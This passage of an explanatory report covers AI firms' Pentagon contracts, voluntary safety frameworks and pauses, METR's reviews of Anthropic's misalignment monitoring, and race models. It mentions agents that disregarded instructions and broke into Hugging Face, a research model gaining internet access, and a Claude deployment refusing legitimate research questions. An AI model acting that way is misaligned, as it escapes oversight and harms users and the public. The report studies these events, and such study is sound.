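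On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

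Meanwhile the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it on Pentagon work, though other agencies may still buy it. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Even if that estimate is too high, the loss was many times larger than the contract at stake. Anthropic had enough other customers to survive it and sell shares to the public in November. A start-up that got most of its revenue from one government department probably wouldn't have survived.

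### The terms OpenAI accepted

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon on the day of Anthropic's deadline. Sam Altman had said in February that OpenAI shared Anthropic's red lines, and he gave assurances that the bans on domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons remained. But the contract allows "all lawful purposes", according to Reason, and restricts those uses only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The department writes its own policy, so it could loosen that part of the limit without asking OpenAI.

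Some customers boycotted ChatGPT, and at least one senior employee resigned. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Altman apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it. OpenAI has published only part of the contract, which makes it hard to judge. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Nolan that it seemed to rule out some kinds of domestic surveillance, but that other clauses might undermine this.

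### Google's weapons pledge

Google had once promised more than either rival. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Alex Turner traces its promises to the ban on military use that DeepMind's founders asked for when they sold the company to Google in 2014. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and several resigned. Google chose not to renew the contract, then published principles that ruled out AI for weapons designed mainly to injure people and for surveillance that violated international norms.

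That same year DeepMind signed a separate pledge to "neither participate in nor support" the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Demis Hassabis and Jeff Dean, now Google's chief scientist, also signed it.

On 4 February 2025 Google removed the bans on weapons and surveillance from its principles, in an announcement that Hassabis co-wrote. He later said that nothing had changed, because Google had always weighed benefits against harms and required the benefits to be substantially greater. He also argued that the world had become more dangerous and that companies needed to work with governments to defend democratic values. That may be a good reason to change the rule, but the rule did change. Under the 2018 principles an employee could refuse a weapons contract without weighing its benefits against its harms, whereas now the decision depends on how executives see the benefits.

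In late April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful purpose. More than 600 employees had signed a letter asking chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse, and the number of signatories later reached about 1,000. Under the contract, Gemini "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but legal experts told Nolan that this wording places no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. Google can't veto lawful uses, and it must help adjust Gemini's safety filters when the government asks. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the Centre for the Future of Intelligence, said that on the available evidence the terms were "strictly weaker" than OpenAI's.

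Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the US military and will continue to. It can point out that OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon accepted similar terms, and that refusing carries serious legal and business risks, as Anthropic found.

Google still turns down some military work. In February 2026 it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, according to records seen by Bloomberg News, although it officially cited a lack of resources. Ethics reviewers can assess a drone swarm because they know its purpose, but they have much less to assess when a customer buys a general-purpose model for any lawful use and keeps the details classified.

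### Turner's campaign

Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, doubted that another mass petition would work, so he concentrated on Dean, whose departure would have badly hurt Google. About 250 colleagues signed an appeal asking Dean to stop any deal that crossed the red lines. Dean did sign a court brief supporting Anthropic, although Google had stayed silent in public.

Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal with draft contract language. It required human control over targeting and banned using AI to turn bulk data into profiles of people who weren't already under investigation. A neutral auditor would check compliance with the targeting rule. Seven senior employees would review military contracts and could delay them by no more than ten days. Google's leaders could overrule the reviewers, but would have to disclose this in a yearly report to AI staff. The proposal had nearly everything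 a working rule needs, but no executive was willing to lose the contract.

Turner sent the proposal to Hassabis, who passed it to senior policy staff. Some of their junior colleagues looked at it, but the senior staff never replied to him. A few weeks later Turner learned from a group chat that Google had signed. He left on 9 June without another job.

Turner thinks Dean could have stopped the deal by threatening to resign, and guesses that Dean made no such threat, because otherwise the contract would contain at least some binding limits. This is speculation, since Google might have let Dean go, or the Pentagon might have rejected any limits. Turner's argument about the pledge is stronger. He argues that people who signed it should explain how staying at Google is consistent with it, say that they no longer hold it, or leave.

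Language models can help choose targets without running on the drone, which one Google researcher told Nolan today's models are too large and slow to do. A signatory could argue that selling a general-purpose model isn't the same as supporting autonomous weapons, but Google has no good way of finding out whether the Pentagon uses Gemini to choose targets. Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude either, so even a firm contractual ban would have depended on trust or an auditor.

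### Who should limit the military

Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Amodei, complained about depending on a supplier "who wants to insert their policy preferences in the middle of an operation". His complaint has a serious democratic argument behind it, since voters can remove a president but not Amodei. If one chief executive may forbid autonomous weapons, another may refuse to help defend an ally whom most voters want to defend. Milton Friedman's objection to executives who make public policy also applies, even though Amodei was giving up revenue to do it.

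The Pentagon also said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which it called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If that is true, Anthropic's limits would have prevented very little and added the risk of a dispute at a bad moment. The appeals court took that risk seriously. It cited the government's evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. (That was a commercial version of Claude at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.)

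However, refusing to sell something isn't the same as making policy. The Pentagon could buy from other companies, and did. Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose any supplier it likes, and objected only to the punishment.

"Lawful" also covers a lot that no elected body has approved. Legal experts told Nolan that US agencies can buy personal data from commercial brokers and use AI to assemble it into detailed pictures of Americans' lives. Congress has never voted to allow mass surveillance by this route, but it hasn't stopped it either. The democratic argument is therefore a good reason for Congress to set the limits, but a much weaker reason to leave them to the defence secretary, whose own department they would restrain.

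Until Congress acts, the timing of a company's objection matters. If both sides sign a limit before delivery, the military can plan around it and find another supplier for the excluded work. Switching a model off during an operation could get soldiers killed. Anthropic raised its objections during contract talks and had no technical means of enforcing its usage policy afterwards. Being able to negotiate limits but not technically enforce them seems to be about as much control as a company should have over an army.

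### Advertising in ChatGPT

Many founders will have to decide whether to sell access to their users, as OpenAI did when it brought advertising to ChatGPT. Zoë Hitzig, who resigned over that decision, expected the first adverts to follow OpenAI's rules on labelling and privacy. She worried that later ones might not, because advertising revenue would give the company a strong incentive to override its rules.

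Google dropped its weapons principles after less than seven years, so she had reason to worry that OpenAI would abandon its advertising rules. OpenAI could make those rules harder to abandon by putting them in its contract with users and promising not to weaken them without each user's consent. It would then have to give up some revenue whenever users refused.

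## Promises to test, delay or withhold a model, and how far they were kept

Frontier developers have promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, and not to release a model, or even finish training it, if they can't make it safe. Most of these promises began as voluntary, with no law requiring companies to make or keep them. The most detailed ones are in safety frameworks, published policies that specify the tests, safeguards or delays that particular model capabilities trigger.

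### How a safety framework works

In February 2025, as Anthropic was about to release Claude 3.7 Sonnet, members of its safety team warned Dario Amodei that people might be able to use the model to make biological weapons. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, describes how the company applied its framework.

A framework starts with a capability threshold, a description of what a model must be able to do before the company treats it as dangerous. Anthropic's threshold was a model that could significantly help someone with basic technical knowledge to make or use such a weapon. A model below the threshold might provide information on the subject, but no more reliably or fully than an internet search. The company then tests the model, which took Anthropic's staff almost a week.

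If a model crosses the threshold, the company has to add safeguards, which for this threshold were stronger protection against theft of the model and filters to block dangerous answers. Someone then decides whether to go ahead with the release. If the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic's rules called for a stopgap, such as deliberately weakening the model or postponing its release. The team concluded that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late.

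Amodei ordered those tests while rivals were preparing their own models and he was closing an investment round that valued Anthropic at more than $61 billion. The framework therefore had some effect even when a delay was inconvenient. But it delayed Anthropic by only about a week, and the test results were what the company wanted.

The last part of a framework is the exception clause, which sets out when the company may depart from the other parts. The founder of the five-person firm that ranks job applicants could fit a whole framework on one page. The firm's two-point limit on its paired test would be the threshold, and a failing update would wait until someone fixed it. An exception might let the founder ship a failing update to close a security hole. A second exception that applied whenever a competitor sold something less fair would mean the framework rarely stopped an update.

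### Where companies keep their discretion

The wording of a threshold leaves a lot to judgement. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) sets the companies' texts side by side. OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical weapons is "meaningful" help to a novice, compared with the tools available in 2021. Meta asks how far a model would "uniquely enable" an attack. OpenAI's baseline stays fixed at 2021 however good other AI models become, whereas a Meta model might no longer "uniquely enable" an attack once a rival released one with the same knowledge.

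Numerical scores leave less room for argument than descriptions, but they are useful only if they affect a company's decisions. xAI's framework relies heavily on such scores, yet the Future of Life Institute found no procedure connecting a bad score to a release decision. Microsoft prefers descriptions because the science of measuring these risks is still young. That is a fair reason, but descriptions also let Microsoft decide case by case.

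Testers also have discretion, and a model may look harmless if they give it poor tools, too few attempts or clumsy instructions. Good testers therefore try to draw out everything a model can do, as a determined criminal would. Only seven of the 12 frameworks METR compared included an intention to do this.

Somebody then has to judge whether the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI's framework requires them to "sufficiently minimize" the risk and gives the company's leaders the final say. A company can also change its thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, describes policy changes since the previous report, including new thresholds for models that automate AI research and models that help develop novel biological and chemical weapons.

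A company may revise a threshold because the first version was a bad guess, so a revision isn't necessarily a retreat. The problem is that the same company writes the threshold, chooses and grades the test, and can amend the rules afterwards. It could easily give up some of that discretion by publishing the test and the passing score before anyone runs the test.

### Eight promises to the White House

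The first large set of promises dates from 2023, when the Biden administration persuaded leading AI companies to make eight commitments. They covered testing, sharing information about dangers, protecting models from theft, paying outsiders who find flaws, labelling AI-generated content, reporting publicly, studying harm to society and working on problems such as disease and climate change. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more that September, and Apple in July 2024.

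Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked what the 16 companies had done. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had hired outsiders to attack its models, and searched the companies' own publications up to the end of 2024 for answers. A company got a point on a question only if they found enough published evidence for a yes.

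OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83.3%), and Apple scored lowest, with four (13.3%). Apple had signed less than six months before the cut-off, so it had less time than the others. The average score was 53%. The six highest scorers were all members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and each scored at least 60%.

The weakest area by far was the security of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals them can run the model without its maker's filters or monitoring. The average score was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Some had a good reason, since they mostly don't develop models and have few weights to steal. But Meta and Nvidia, which train their own models, also scored zero. Companies may also keep quiet about their security to avoid helping thieves.

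Wang and colleagues blame much of this on the design of the commitments. The wording was vague, very different businesses made the same promises, and nobody was responsible for checking that they were kept. The researchers suggest requiring companies to report publicly, six months after signing, what they did about each promise and whether they would have done it anyway. Without the second disclosure, a company that already paid outsiders for finding flaws could sign, change nothing and get full marks.

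### Twelve frameworks from 20 signatories

The commitments companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 were easier to check, because signatories agreed to publish a safety framework. Sixteen companies signed at the time and four joined later. By December 2025, 12 companies had published a framework, according to METR, so eight of the 20 signatories had not.

A published framework may also lack important parts. Of the 12 published frameworks, nine included capability thresholds, nine included conditions for stopping a release, and eight included conditions for stopping a model's development. Fewer than half of the signatories had therefore published a framework with a capability threshold.

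Later counts of kept promises will be poorer evidence of how well voluntary promises work, because the law now requires some of what companies used to promise voluntarily. Since 1 January 2026, a California law has required large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*).

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, voluntarily promised to assess the safety of their models before release. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for hacking skill and for the ability to copy themselves, but it has not published the results, so outsiders cannot tell whether it kept its promise.

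### What the Future of Life Institute's grades measure

The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index covers more than one set of promises. The institute gathered evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators, using company publications, test results and a questionnaire that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded each company in six areas on a scale from 0 to 4.3, and the institute averaged their grades.

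| Company | Overall grade (score) | Safety framework | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | D |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | F |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F |

"Existential safety" covers how a company plans to prevent its AI from causing a catastrophe for humanity, how it monitors and controls its models, and how it supports research on the problem. Every company did badly here. Among other things, the reviewers objected that the companies rely on methods that detect a dangerous model but don't prevent one.

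The institute campaigns on AI risk, so it is not a neutral examiner. In 2023 it organised an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models. Its indicators include whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence and whether the company took part in the institute's own survey. A company that thinks extinction is very unlikely would lose marks for a difference of opinion. The reviewers also chose their own weights, and their individual grades are secret, so readers can't tell how far they disagreed.

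For these reasons, the exact grades don't mean much. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C in this edition, missing the C+ by about two hundredths of a point. The large gap between Anthropic and Mistral is more informative, because no plausible change in the weights would close it.

### What published evidence leaves out

Wang and colleagues scored only what companies published about themselves, and much of the institute's evidence came from the same kind of source. A low grade may therefore reflect secrecy, as with the whistleblowing scores. DeepSeek, for example, got an F for risk assessment, but it reportedly ran tests that nobody outside the company has seen.

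A score can also be too generous. OpenAI's 83.3% covers a period that includes its reported failure to give the Superalignment team the computing power it had promised. Wang and colleagues excluded press reports and leaks to judge every company on the same kind of evidence. That is sensible, but it means a broken promise hardly affects a company's score unless the company announces it.

Disclosure has some value, because critics can check published test results and a company will be embarrassed if it breaks a rule it has published. But evidence of conduct has to come from times when a company had something to lose by keeping its promise, and there were several in 2026. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so its grades don't reflect the Hugging Face incident or anything companies did afterwards.

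### Giving up the promise to pause alone

Eight companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, set out in their frameworks when they would stop developing a model. By the summer of 2026, those four had weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally as a model approached a danger threshold, according to the Future of Life Institute. Some had made the promise depend on what competitors do, which the reviewers called a "moving goalpost".

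Anthropic's retreat attracted the most criticism because the company had done the most to promote such promises. Version 3.0 of its policy, adopted in the first half of 2026, dropped the commitment to slow down or stop if Anthropic couldn't show that the risk was acceptable. Anthropic now makes a weaker promise, to delay only while it believes it has a significant lead. The policy also separates what Anthropic will do alone from what the company thinks every developer should have to do.

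thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls the new version "a plan of action, not a set of commitments" and says the change broke promises that people had relied on when making important decisions. He also finds the two lists awkward. If the rules for everyone describe what it would take to keep the world safe, then an Anthropic that does less is, by its own account, not doing enough.

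Under version 3.0, Anthropic now publishes a report on the overall risk from its models every three to six months, keeps a public plan for future safety work, and gives its executives, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust a chance to object before a big advance in capabilities. The risk reports have been useful to outsiders, perhaps more so than a pause promise that nobody had yet tested.

Amodei's defence is that the company needs flexibility. He gave it in October in a long reply to Nathan Calvin, an advocate of AI regulation. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reproduces the reply. Amodei also repeated his argument that Anthropic has the most influence at the frontier, and it could lose its place there if it paused alone for long.

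The case for flexibility has some merit. Companies had to guess which tests would matter when they wrote the first frameworks, and it would be silly to stop for months because a model had passed a badly designed test. That justifies correcting the test or the threshold, but it doesn't explain why the duty to pause should depend on a rival's progress. A model that could help to start a pandemic is no safer because another company has one too. At most, the rival's model reduces the good that a pause would do.

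All three leading developers still say they might pause development together. Anthropic and OpenAI have each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing, and Demis Hassabis has said he would support a pause. But the Future of Life Institute points out that each offer applies only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stop at the same time on terms everyone can verify. None of the three has offered to go first or said what would start or end such a pause.

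### Holding back Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's decision not to sell Claude Mythos Preview to the public was probably the most expensive act of restraint in 2026. The model could find zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's makers) and write working attacks on them without human guidance. It found thousands, in nearly every major operating system and web browser, for as little as $50 a run.

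Anthropic first gave access to Claude Mythos to a limited group of organisations so that they could repair their software before a wider release. According to thezvi's *Claude Mythos*, it was the first model since GPT-2 that a developer initially kept from public use altogether. OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019 because it didn't know what people would do with it, and the model turned out to be harmless. The danger from Mythos was specific, and Anthropic could demonstrate it by pointing to bugs the model had found.

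Amodei says Anthropic had models of this class in February but didn't make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against misuse. According to thezvi, he thinks Anthropic gave up much of a lead of several months. That is only his estimate, but the delay must have cost Anthropic substantial revenue, since customers would have paid a great deal for the best model available. Anthropic also got favourable publicity and closer ties with large technology companies, but a company that cared only about revenue would very likely have released the models sooner.

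A company's judgement can also differ widely from a government's. In June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a version with added safeguards, and within days the US Commerce Department ordered its suspension on national security grounds.

A smaller sacrifice may be even better evidence, because Anthropic makes it every day. Its filters for biological weapons are so strict that they block a lot of legitimate research. Amodei, who trained as a biologist, says that biologists joke about them and that competitors advertise more permissive models, but Anthropic has kept the filters.

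A company can still use a model that it withholds from the public. The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran mostly on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, so a promise about releases would have made no difference. The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI assess the risks of using a model internally before its staff use it widely. Any framework that covers only releases needs to add the same requirement.

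### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

OpenAI has twice paused work on its own models. On 18 August, it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, as Axios reported. It also paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

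OpenAI used the second pause to make changes, which it describes in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Its frontier training now runs without live internet access, and it continually has its strongest models try to break out so that staff can find the weak points. A central system can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. OpenAI also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. Some of these improvements deal directly with what went wrong in July.

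Both pauses were short, and OpenAI stopped only after something had already gone wrong. They were closer to stopping to fix a known fault than to waiting until the technology was understood. Even so, they are some evidence against the claim that a developer can't stop alone without falling behind. OpenAI shut down its most important training for 11 days without asking Anthropic or Google to do the same, and it remained one of the leading developers.

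A founder who promises to pause only if rivals also pause should say how long a pause they mean. A company can clearly survive stopping alone for two weeks, though stopping alone for two years may well ruin it.

### Amodei's call to slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a 12 September essay that other chief executives quickly endorsed, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for changing his mind about the speed of AI development. AI had begun to do much of the work of building its successors, which could lead to models that improve faster than people can learn to control them. The Hugging Face incident also alarmed him. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar swarm of agents, just as likely to disregard its instructions but more skilled, could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

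Amodei thinks earlier calls for a pause made little sense, because the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. He compares studying them to experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. Current models do lie, cheat and attack computers, so researchers can now study that behaviour. He believes a slowdown that gained "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk.

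He proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees, democratic countries would agree on standards and limits, and governments would then seek an agreement with China. The last two steps depend on governments, but Anthropic committed to the first at once, whatever its rivals did.

METR soon found that Anthropic had improved its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly thanks to help from AI. By this measure, Anthropic had made as much progress in one year as in the previous two, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Most of that year came before the essay, so the finding doesn't show that Amodei broke his word. But Anthropic would have to roughly halve its pace on this measure just to return to the speed of 2025.

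### Six weeks, or two to three days

On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) described the steps Anthropic was taking on its own. It had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment, though no incident had forced it to. It would hold back general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. As an experiment, it would also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on making models more capable. Amodei still rejects a full pause because he thinks it is infeasible, would harm people who need AI's benefits, and would help authoritarian states.

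In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, forecasters at the AI Futures Project gave a median estimate that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days.

The estimate is only two to three days because just one training run was delayed. Anthropic's smaller experiments continued, its existing models were still helping with research, and its rivals kept training. At that rate, gaining the extra year that Amodei hoped for in September would take about 120 to 180 such delays. The estimate comes from a model that involves a lot of guesswork, and the true figure could be several times larger, but one delay would still gain far less than a year.

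The delay buys almost no time, but it might have other benefits. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its model weights harder to steal, the benefit could last for years. The delay also shows other companies that a competitor can hold up its own training.

Anthropic's waiting period, 14 days, is just as modest. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, had already compared Amodei's September plan to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the only sane course is to stop. After the second essay he changed the 50 to 85. He supposes, optimistically, that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from extremely dangerous AI, in which case the waits would total 84 days. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days, at least four times Anthropic's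 current 14.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* raises a different objection, that nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether the delay happened, because no outsider saw the original schedule or will see the training start. Anthropic had also listed a delay of "more than a month" as a risk to investors in its October share prospectus, before presenting it in November as an act of responsibility. The article accepts that the prospectus is a reason to believe the schedule did change, since a false statement there could land the company in court. Anthropic still released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the September essay and two more models on 9 November.

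Amodei hopes that rivals will copy such steps. He says that when a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but worries that candidates may mention the practice mainly to fit in at Anthropic, which would give the other companies a false impression. The idea is plausible, but recruitment can spread only the practices that candidates know about, and outsiders can't easily see a six-week change to a private schedule.

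### What METR could and couldn't verify

Anthropic's risk reports are the most serious attempt by a frontier developer to let outsiders judge its claims, and METR has reviewed parts of one. In August 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on 20 October, assesses that argument.

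Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models weren't yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and much less because of its safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Reassurance based on the models' limited capabilities is much weaker, because it stops holding as the models improve.

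The reviewers read a fuller version of the report than the one Anthropic published. Some of the examples left out of the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Even a careful reader of everything public would therefore have been too confident in the monitoring. This is the clearest evidence so far that a company's disclosures can mislead even when it discloses more than its rivals.

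Jurkovic and colleagues based their review only on Anthropic's internal report, so they could test its reasoning but not the underlying facts. Anthropic had the right to redact or veto the review. It did neither, and they say the company's comments led only to minor changes and didn't alter their conclusions. Anthropic deserves credit for letting such criticism appear, but readers would never have known about a review it had vetoed.

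METR got much better access for a second review, on the risk that AI speeds up its own development. Four of its researchers spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. If experts with that much access couldn't be sure whether a model had crossed a threshold, any framework that relies on such thresholds has a serious problem.

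This time Anthropic used its right to redact. It removed the most important evidence on the grounds that competitors could use it to speed up their own research, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). METR could still tell readers when its findings depended on redacted material. Anthropic's reason is a good one, because publishing ways to speed up AI research would make the race harder to slow. But the redactions leave the public having to trust METR, which in turn needs Anthropic's permission to see the evidence. METR takes no payment for this work, although companies give it free use of their models.

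Anthropic has since said that it is giving six METR staff the employee-like access that Amodei promised in September. They could easily check some of his promises. For example, Anthropic could show them the original training schedule, let them publish whether the company delayed the next model's pretraining until January, and give up any right to redact their answer.

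## Why competition weakens voluntary restraint, and what outside rules add

Some frontier developers now say they will pause only if their rivals do. Competition can push even a founder who sincerely wants to be careful into this position.

### A game for two companies

Suppose two AI companies each choose between testing a new model fully (careful) and cutting the tests short (fast). The numbers in the table are invented, and higher numbers are better for the company. Each cell lists Company A's result first.

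| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A is fast** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If company B is careful, company A gets 3 by being careful and 4 by being fast, because it wins customers while B is still testing. If B is fast, A gets 1 by being careful and 2 by being fast. So A gains 1 from speed whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both companies go fast and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both were careful. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

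Now suppose A's founder has moral scruples that make racing feel as bad as losing *m* points. To the founder, racing is then worth 4 − *m* if B is careful and 2 − *m* if B races, while care is still worth 3 or 1. The founder prefers care in both cases if *m* is greater than 1. But if B's founder has no such scruples, B still races. A gets 1 and B gets 4, so the less careful company does better. If A's investors then bring in a chief executive whose *m* is only 0.5, A will race as well.

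With a penalty of 2 on every fast company, both companies choose care, whatever their founders believe, and neither incurs the penalty. Against a careful rival, speed is then worth 2 and care is worth 3. Against a fast rival, speed is worth 0 and care is worth 1. Any penalty above 1 would have the same effect if companies were certain to be caught. If a regulator catches only half of the fast companies, the average penalty is 1, which only cancels the gain from speed. A rule therefore needs inspectors or informants as well as fines.

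Regulators can also punish development that benefits society. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) describes a race model in which penalties help when companies choose unsafe development but society would be better off with safe development. In the same model, when the danger is small and the benefit of speed is large, penalising every fast company holds back useful inventions.

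### What the game leaves out

Real companies release models repeatedly, so they can punish a rival that rushes a release. Suppose two companies start out careful, and each will race permanently after the other's first rushed release. A company that rushes first gains 1 now (4 instead of 3) and loses 1 in every later round (2 instead of 3). If it values each round at a fraction *d* of the round before, its later losses add up to *d*/(1 − *d*), which is at least 1 when *d* is at least one half. Two companies that value future rounds this much could therefore both stay careful without government rules.

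Rival companies can hold each other to voluntary restraint only if each can see when the other cheats, and outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic delayed a training run. The companies also have to expect to keep competing, so that cheating now can be punished later. A founder who thinks the first company to build superintelligence will win everything has little reason to fear a rival's retaliation afterwards.

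The game also leaves out reputation, which can make care more profitable if customers can recognise it, and the harm a catastrophe would do to the company that caused it. Suppose each fast company imposes an expected loss of 0.5 on itself and 0.5 on its rival. Racing still leaves a company better off, because it gains 1 and bears only half of the damage it does to the two of them. Its calculation doesn't include any damage to the public.

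Foreign rivals are the hardest omission to deal with. If B is in another country, a penalty that applies only to A has the same effect as voluntary restraint by A, leaving A with 1 and B with 4. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) says that regulation can sometimes control a race to the bottom within one state, but that this is much harder between states. It notes that critics of regulation, including the Trump administration, already cite the risk of losing ground to competitors.

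### What race models and experiments have found

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the classic mathematical model, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner then causes a disaster with a probability of 1 minus its safety level. Teams also have a level of enmity, *e*, which ranges from 0, where they don't mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

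If nobody knows how capable any team is, each of *n* teams chooses a safety level of μ/(*e* × *n*), or full safety if that exceeds 1. When μ and the enmity *e* are both 1, two teams each choose a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. With two teams and an enmity of 0.5, it falls to zero. The main result is that more hostility makes a disaster more likely, and in most cases adding another team does too. This is a problem for founders who start another company because they think the existing ones are reckless.

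Armstrong and colleagues also found that if the two teams in the first example can see each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, because a team with a narrow lead cuts its safety precautions to stay ahead. A law that made companies reveal how close their capabilities are might therefore speed up the race. Making them reveal their safeguards and accidents seems much safer.

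People behaved somewhat like this in a laboratory version of the race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports the choices of 338 participants who played in pairs. In each round, a player moved one step by developing safely or one and a half steps by developing unsafely. Unsafe development also brought a larger immediate payoff, but it raised the risk of a setback if the player won or tied the race. The researchers had predicted that people would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no significant difference. Players tended to choose unsafe development when their opponent had just done so, and more often when they were behind. The researchers hadn't planned to test these patterns, so the experiment should be repeated. The players also weren't running companies, but the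 result fits the companies' promises to pause, which lapse when a rival gets close.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to estimate how much one company's restraint is worth. In the model, three equal companies race from AI that can automate the programming of AI to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The race takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, a figure taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. The companies race partly to win the market and partly because each takes into account only a third of the danger it creates.

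A common rule chosen to maximise the three companies' joint payoff would lengthen the period to 69 months and cut the risk to about 6%. If only one company slowed to that pace, its rivals would reduce the share of computing power they spend on more capable models from 50% to 35%, and the risk would be 57%. One company acting alone would therefore achieve about 27% as much as the rule.

These percentages aren't forecasts. If racing carries a 25% risk instead, Gan finds that the common rule cuts it to about 4%, a much smaller gain. The model also leaves out the revenue companies earn along the way. But the exact figures don't change the conclusion that restraint by one company helps somewhat and a rule for all companies helps far more. If the 57% were right, even a founder who slowed down alone would make a meaningful difference, cutting the risk by 18 percentage points.

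### Huang, Zuckerberg and the market

Jensen Huang and Mark Zuckerberg believe that customers and courts already penalise careless companies enough to make speed without safety unprofitable.

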